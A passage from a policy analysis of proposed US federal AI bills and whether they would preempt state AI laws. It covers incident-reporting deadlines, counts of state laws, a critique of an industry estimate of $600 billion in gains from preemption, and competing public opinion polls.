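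New York's deadline is the same as the federal one, so the two rules are equally strong on timing. The state's lawyers would argue that a report to state officials, backed by state penalties, protects New Yorkers in a way that a report to Washington does not. The company would answer that sending the same facts to a second office adds no protection.

California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which would lose its right to receive them if federal law overrode the state's rule. The July bill let state attorneys general opt in to receive federal incident reports, so California could still have received the information, but its emergency planners would have seen it only if the attorney general's office passed it on.

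Keeping California's slower deadline would add little burden for the company. It must prepare a report by March 4 anyway, and would have another 12 days to send a version to California. Congress could therefore leave weaker state deadlines in place without much harm to developers, and avoid some lawsuits over which rules are weaker. Differences in what companies have to report, and to whom, are a greater burden.

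Laws that differ in kind are much harder to rank. A state might give developers ten days to report incidents but also require reports of smaller ones, such as a medical chatbot giving a few patients dangerous advice. The federal rule would be faster and the state rule would cover more, so judges could reach opposite results depending on whether they looked at speed or coverage. Schruers gave a real example from online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. There is no single scale for comparing the protection age checks give children with the privacy that data limits give users.

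Whistleblower rules raise the same problem. The July bill would have let members of the public, including a developer's employees, report incidents to the government confidentially. But the analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could report a hidden incident and then lose their job. A state law might set a later deadline for companies but protect employees who report incidents. If most incidents come to light through employees, that law could be more protective in practice.

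Congress can choose who makes these comparisons. The federal law on electronic fund transfers, which also lets more protective state laws stand, assigns the decision to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The obvious counterpart in the FRONTIER Act is the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The July bill gave that officer the power to write rules, and the Secretary of Commerce would make the appointment. If Congress chose the Under Secretary, the decision would rest until January 2029 with an administration that has spent a year trying to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, and it could find many of those laws weaker than the federal one.

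If the bill doesn't say who decides which state laws it displaces, judges would decide. For example, if a state attorney general sued a developer for filing a report late, the developer would argue that federal law had displaced the deadline, and the court would rule on that one provision. This process would be slow, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree, but it would be harder for one administration to set aside many state laws at once.

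California has already provided a way to avoid part of the dispute. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer that follows the accepted rule also meets its state duty. If other states copied this, companies could file one report, and each state would still decide whether the federal rule was good enough.

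### The bills on the table in early December

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues describe a similar structure in all three, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would arrange evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main federal power |
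|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organizations | Could block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

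None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It is a large change from June, when Trahan herself was offering a three-year ban on state rules about AI development. But the change is more evident among Democrats than in Congress as a whole. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor, and the Republicans who wanted to override state laws have not publicly accepted a federal minimum.

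The federal minimum would also work differently in the three bills. Under the MONITOR Act, a company could win federal approval for a model and still face a stricter state law when it released it. Many companies would expect a federal license to be enough to release a model, and would probably ask Congress to make it so. The revised FRONTIER Act would cause less conflict of this kind because it sets no binding safety standards, although companies could still object to answering to two sets of auditors.

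The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require humans to oversee the company's AI research, which could in effect forbid fully automating it. States would have little reason to pass stricter rules on those subjects once the federal ones applied.

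The bill would almost immediately allow the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency orders halting dangerous models, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the federal rules would begin in July 2028. New York's reporting rules start in January 2027 and Illinois's audits a year later. Because the bill would leave stronger state laws in force, both could apply to developers before most of the federal rules did.

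## What is known about the costs and benefits of separate state laws

The three bills under consideration in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force, so companies would have to follow both federal and state rules. The burden would depend on how many state laws bind companies and how much it costs to follow several that differ.

### Counting the laws

Supporters of preemption usually cite the number of bills. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group CCIA, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). MultiState, which tracks state legislation for paying clients, had counted 1,136 bills and 136 laws by November 21 of that year.

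According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), only 26 of the 136 laws place duties on private developers or deployers. Of the others, 65 restrict deepfakes, 19 bind only public agencies and 26 impose no duties at all, such as a Mississippi law on an AI task force. Some of the laws that bind private developers or deployers are minor. Oregon's, for example, says that only a human may use certain nursing titles. But MultiState left out a Texas law that requires websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request, so the true count could be a little higher or lower than 26.

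Wagener's totals for individual states don't reliably show where companies face duties. He counts ten AI laws in North Dakota and three in California, because he used data last updated on July 10, before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September. MultiState's 26 laws include eight from California and none from North Dakota.

Other researchers also found at most a few dozen state laws that could affect private companies' AI work. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found 210 such bills in 2025, of which about 20 passed. Its *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 such laws in 14 states from 2023 to 2025. Hayden's *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* (2026) counts 33 in 12 states over the same period, out of 276 AI laws. The researchers define these laws differently, since MultiState's list for 2025 alone covers 13 states, more than Hayden found over three years.

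White House adviser David Sacks cited about 1,200 bills introduced in 2026 as evidence that states were going in "fifty different directions", a claim that Hayden disputes. Most state AI bills fail. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives a final count for 2025 of 144 laws from 1,208 bills, or 12%. The share was about 16% in 2024.

The number of state AI laws is growing. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws by the middle of that year. These counts don't measure how much each law matters. One strict law in California can change a national product even if the other 49 states do nothing.

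### The $600 billion estimate

Wagener estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 from preemption, with $39 billion coming from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from added tax revenue. He published the estimate on November 28, 2025, while Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defense bill.

The $39 billion comes from professional services such as consulting and accounting, on which the government spends about $1.3 trillion in a decade. Wagener assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research, and that preemption would increase adoption among these contractors by 20%:

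0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

He gives no source for the 20%. The calculation also works only if 20 more workers in every 100 use AI. If 40% of workers would have used it anyway and preemption raised that by a fifth, to 48%, the saving would be under $16 billion. The government would get the full saving only if contractors passed all of it on in lower prices.

Tax revenue contributes far more to the total. Wagener bases his figure for it on a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimated that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would be without AI. Wagener converts this into $47 billion of extra output in 2026, rising to $659 billion in 2035. The extra output over the ten years adds up to about $3.2 trillion,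 and he assumes that the government collects 17.3% of it in taxes, which gives $561 billion.

Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it, and his model contains no assumption about state laws. But Wagener presents the same difference as the gain from preemption. Wagener's total is right only if state laws would otherwise eliminate all of AI's benefit to the economy for ten years. He warns that fragmented rules could slow adoption "to a crawl", but elsewhere he predicts only that it "would likely slow significantly".

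The two halves of the estimate are also inconsistent. In the half about contractors, preemption raises AI adoption by 20%, but the half about the whole economy attributes all of the gains from AI to preemption. If preemption raised adoption by 20% everywhere, and the benefit rose in proportion, it would account for one sixth of the gains, or about $94 billion in tax revenue.

The table uses Wagener's method and changes only the share of AI's benefit that state laws would destroy. The last column applies the same shares to Arnon's "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

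| Share of AI's benefit lost to state laws | Added revenue, Wagener's method | Lower deficits, Arnon's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Wagener's assumption) | $561 billion | $400 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion | $200 billion |
| 20% | $112 billion | $80 billion |
| 5% | $28 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% | $6 billion | $4 billion |

Wagener therefore expects preemption alone to raise more revenue than Arnon expects all of AI to cut from the deficit. Wagener offers no evidence for any particular share, although the share determines nearly the whole result.

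Wagener's estimate changed substantially between May and November 2025, but not because of new evidence about what state laws do. In May, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the savings at up to $269 billion. By November, Wagener had cut the productivity gain from 25% to 15%, which lowered the contract savings from $65 billion to $39 billion. He had also replaced a Goldman Sachs growth forecast with Arnon's and let the gains build up from year to year, which raised the revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion.

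Wagener did, however, use the lowest of the four forecasts he lists, and AI may well add more to the economy than Arnon expected in 2025. Goldman Sachs's newer forecast is nearly seven times as high for 2035. On that forecast, state laws that destroyed only 5% of the benefit would cost the government roughly $190 billion over the decade, though someone would still have to show that the laws have such an effect.

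The estimate also leaves out any harm that state laws prevent and any cost of the federal rules that might replace them. The estimate was meant to apply to a broad ban on state laws aimed at AI. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have blocked state rules on only three subjects, so the $600 billion figure is of little use for judging that bill.

### Strict laws and differing laws

Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Colorado replaced that act before it took effect, so nobody can compare the projection with what happened.

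The projection also measures the cost of a strict law, not the cost of differing state laws. If Congress had enacted Colorado's rules nationally, companies would have had a single standard, but the cost would have been nationwide. Preemption avoids the cost of strict rules only if the federal rules are weaker than the state ones, which is what opponents fear.

Differing laws do the most damage when a company can't obey all of them with one product. Wagener warns that developers may have to follow one state's rules and leave another state, but he doesn't name any two laws that would force that choice or any product that a company has withdrawn.

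MultiState's list contains something close to such a case. Illinois lets only licensed professionals offer therapy, and this rule covers AI services on the internet. Nevada forbids AI to practice mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they tell users they are not human and their suppliers don't sell or share what identifiable users tell the chatbots. A company could therefore offer a therapy chatbot in Utah that it would have to keep out of Illinois and Nevada. The laws don't contradict each other, but a company that obeys all three loses customers in two states. The 2025 House ban would have removed this difference. The FRONTIER Act's original clause would probably have left it in place, because a rule on who may offer therapy doesn't concern catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports.

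More often, one practice satisfies several states' laws. Maryland, Nebraska and Texas all limit the use of software to refuse health insurance claims. An insurer that has a qualified person review the case and make every refusal would probably comply with the central rule in each state. Hayden, whose organization favors state protections for families, sees such overlap as a growing consensus, though he accepts that a carefully limited federal override could be useful.

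The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws are even more alike. A developer that reported every serious incident within 72 hours, and emergencies within 24 hours, would meet the deadlines in all three states. Illinois also requires audits, which don't conflict with the other two laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, which covers both companies, according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. They would be unlikely to support a third law that made compliance unmanageable.

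Large companies can absorb costs that small ones can't. Engine, which lobbies for startups, says their central problem is inconsistency between the rules rather than any single rule. A startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, and it has to review each set even if they are all compatible. In a hypothetical case where a legal review costs $5,000 per state, twelve reviews would cost $60,000. That is 6% of revenue for a company with $1 million in sales, but a negligible share of Google's revenue.

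The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly says that older state laws on privacy and data breaches burden small businesses and startups most. This concession is somewhat more credible because CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* opposes the campaign against state AI laws.

The size of the burden is much harder to estimate. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) tells companies to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks", but by Hayden's count only 12 states had rules for developers or deployers at the end of 2025. The complaint that state laws burden small companies is stronger for chatbot and health care rules than for the frontier laws, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with high revenue. The narrow preemption bills of 2026 mainly targeted the frontier laws, so they would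 have done little for the startups their supporters often mention.

### The race with China

Trump has argued that letting states clutter the rules for such an important industry is too risky in the race with China (Fortune, 2026). That argument holds only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter against Chinese competitors.

The frontier laws don't limit how capable a model may be or require its developer to get a license. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in California, have kept developing stronger models since. This is only weak evidence that the law hasn't slowed them, because they might have moved faster without it. But the best-known interruptions of 2026, the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June and OpenAI's training pause in September, had other causes.

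A state's rules on chatbots or hiring software also apply to Chinese products sold there, so Chinese companies also bear the cost of complying within the United States. That cost could still put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. The claim about China would be more convincing if several states each had to approve a model before its release.

CSIS argues instead that attacking state laws weakens American leadership in technology. It points to public demand for regulation, including a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The survey does not show that state laws help American companies compete, so neither side has much more than a plausible argument on this question.

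### How quickly states correct mistakes

Opponents of preemption argue that states can repair a bad law faster than Congress can. The most useful case is Colorado, where the original sponsor of the state's 2024 act proposed in 2025 to cut back the duties on deployers. Legislators couldn't agree, so they postponed the act's start to June 2026. They replaced it in May 2026, two years after passing it, so no company ever had to comply with the original (LexBlog 2026).

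Other states avoided the same mistake. According to MultiState, legislators introduced about a dozen broad bills on deployers in 2025, but no algorithmic discrimination bill like Colorado's became law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Texas legislators removed many of the private-sector duties from their AI act before passing it. Utah extended the repeal date of its AI Policy Act to July 2027, so its legislators will have to decide again whether to keep it. Engine found that by 2026 states had turned from broad frameworks to rules for particular products and uses.

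Colorado's experience also partly supports the other side. For two years companies didn't know which rules to prepare for, and those that started early may have wasted their effort. The lawsuit by xAI and the federal government may also have hurried the final rewrite, though the lawsuit didn't start that rewrite.

Comparing how well states and Congress correct their mistakes is mostly guesswork, because Congress has passed too few AI laws to have had many mistakes to correct. Alongside the 27 state laws of 2023 to 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum lists only one federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. A legislature that rarely passes AI laws would probably be slow to amend them too. A mistake in a federal ceiling would also apply in every state, and no state could try something better in the meantime. This is a stronger argument against a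 ceiling than Colorado's speed, which was not remarkable.

### What voters say

Both sides also claim public support. In late 2025, the trade group TechNet and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, hired the same polling firm, Morning Consult, less than a month apart. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found strong support for a single national policy, while Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found strong support for state laws. The table also includes surveys by the Institute for Family Studies (*Poll*, conducted with help from the pollster YouGov) and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

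| Poll | Date and sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | November 22–24, 2025; 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% national, 29% states, with no "not sure" option |
| Tech Oversight Project | December 17–19, 2025; 1,800 registered voters | "States should have the ability to pass laws regarding AI", for local needs, or "States should be prohibited from passing laws on AI", to spare companies a patchwork | 57% ability, 24% prohibited, 18% not sure |
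| Institute for Family Studies | November 2025; voters, number not stated | Support or oppose "a provision to a military spending bill that would block states from regulating" AI | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17 to March 20, 2026; 1,330 adults | Should "the federal government" or "state governments" "take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence"? | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |

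The November and December polls used different questions, and voters can't have changed their minds enough between the two to explain the gap in results. TechNet asked whether voters wanted one policy or fifty, without mentioning that one policy might mean forbidding states to act. Tech Oversight mentioned the prohibition, and 24% supported it. A person could want a national policy and also want to keep state laws. 70% of TechNet's respondents agreed with a statement that national standards would be crucial for compliance and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

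TechNet asked its main question again after a long series of statements about China, startups and national security. It also told respondents several times that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills, but not how few had passed. These statements raised support for a single policy only from 71% to 75%, a far smaller difference than the choice of answer options made.

TechNet's summary of its poll is less reliable than the poll's questions. TechNet claims that 68% of voters think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but the question asked about *national* security standards, which few people would expect a city or a state to set.

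Tech Oversight's wording favored the other side. Its poll question said Trump had signed an order that "restricts states from enacting their own laws", although the order left every state free to pass them. The question also came right after others about respondents' opinions of Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and about whether White House dinners give technology companies undue influence.

Some respondents to the Institute for Family Studies' November poll may have objected to using the defense bill rather than to the ban itself. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the institute had already found three-to-one opposition when it asked 763 voters about the ten-year ban in June 2025 (Toscano and Bailey, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*). Trump voters were less settled in November, when 43% opposed the defense bill provision, 25% supported it and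 32% were unsure.

Annenberg's question is the most neutral of the four because it offers no argument for either answer. More Democrats (57%) than Republicans (47%) wanted the federal government to lead, although Democrats in Congress had done the most to block preemption. A federal lead could still leave room for state regulation. In a May 2025 survey of 1,022 voters, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. None of the four questions in the table is about whether states should be able to go further than a federal standard, which is the choice Congress now faces.
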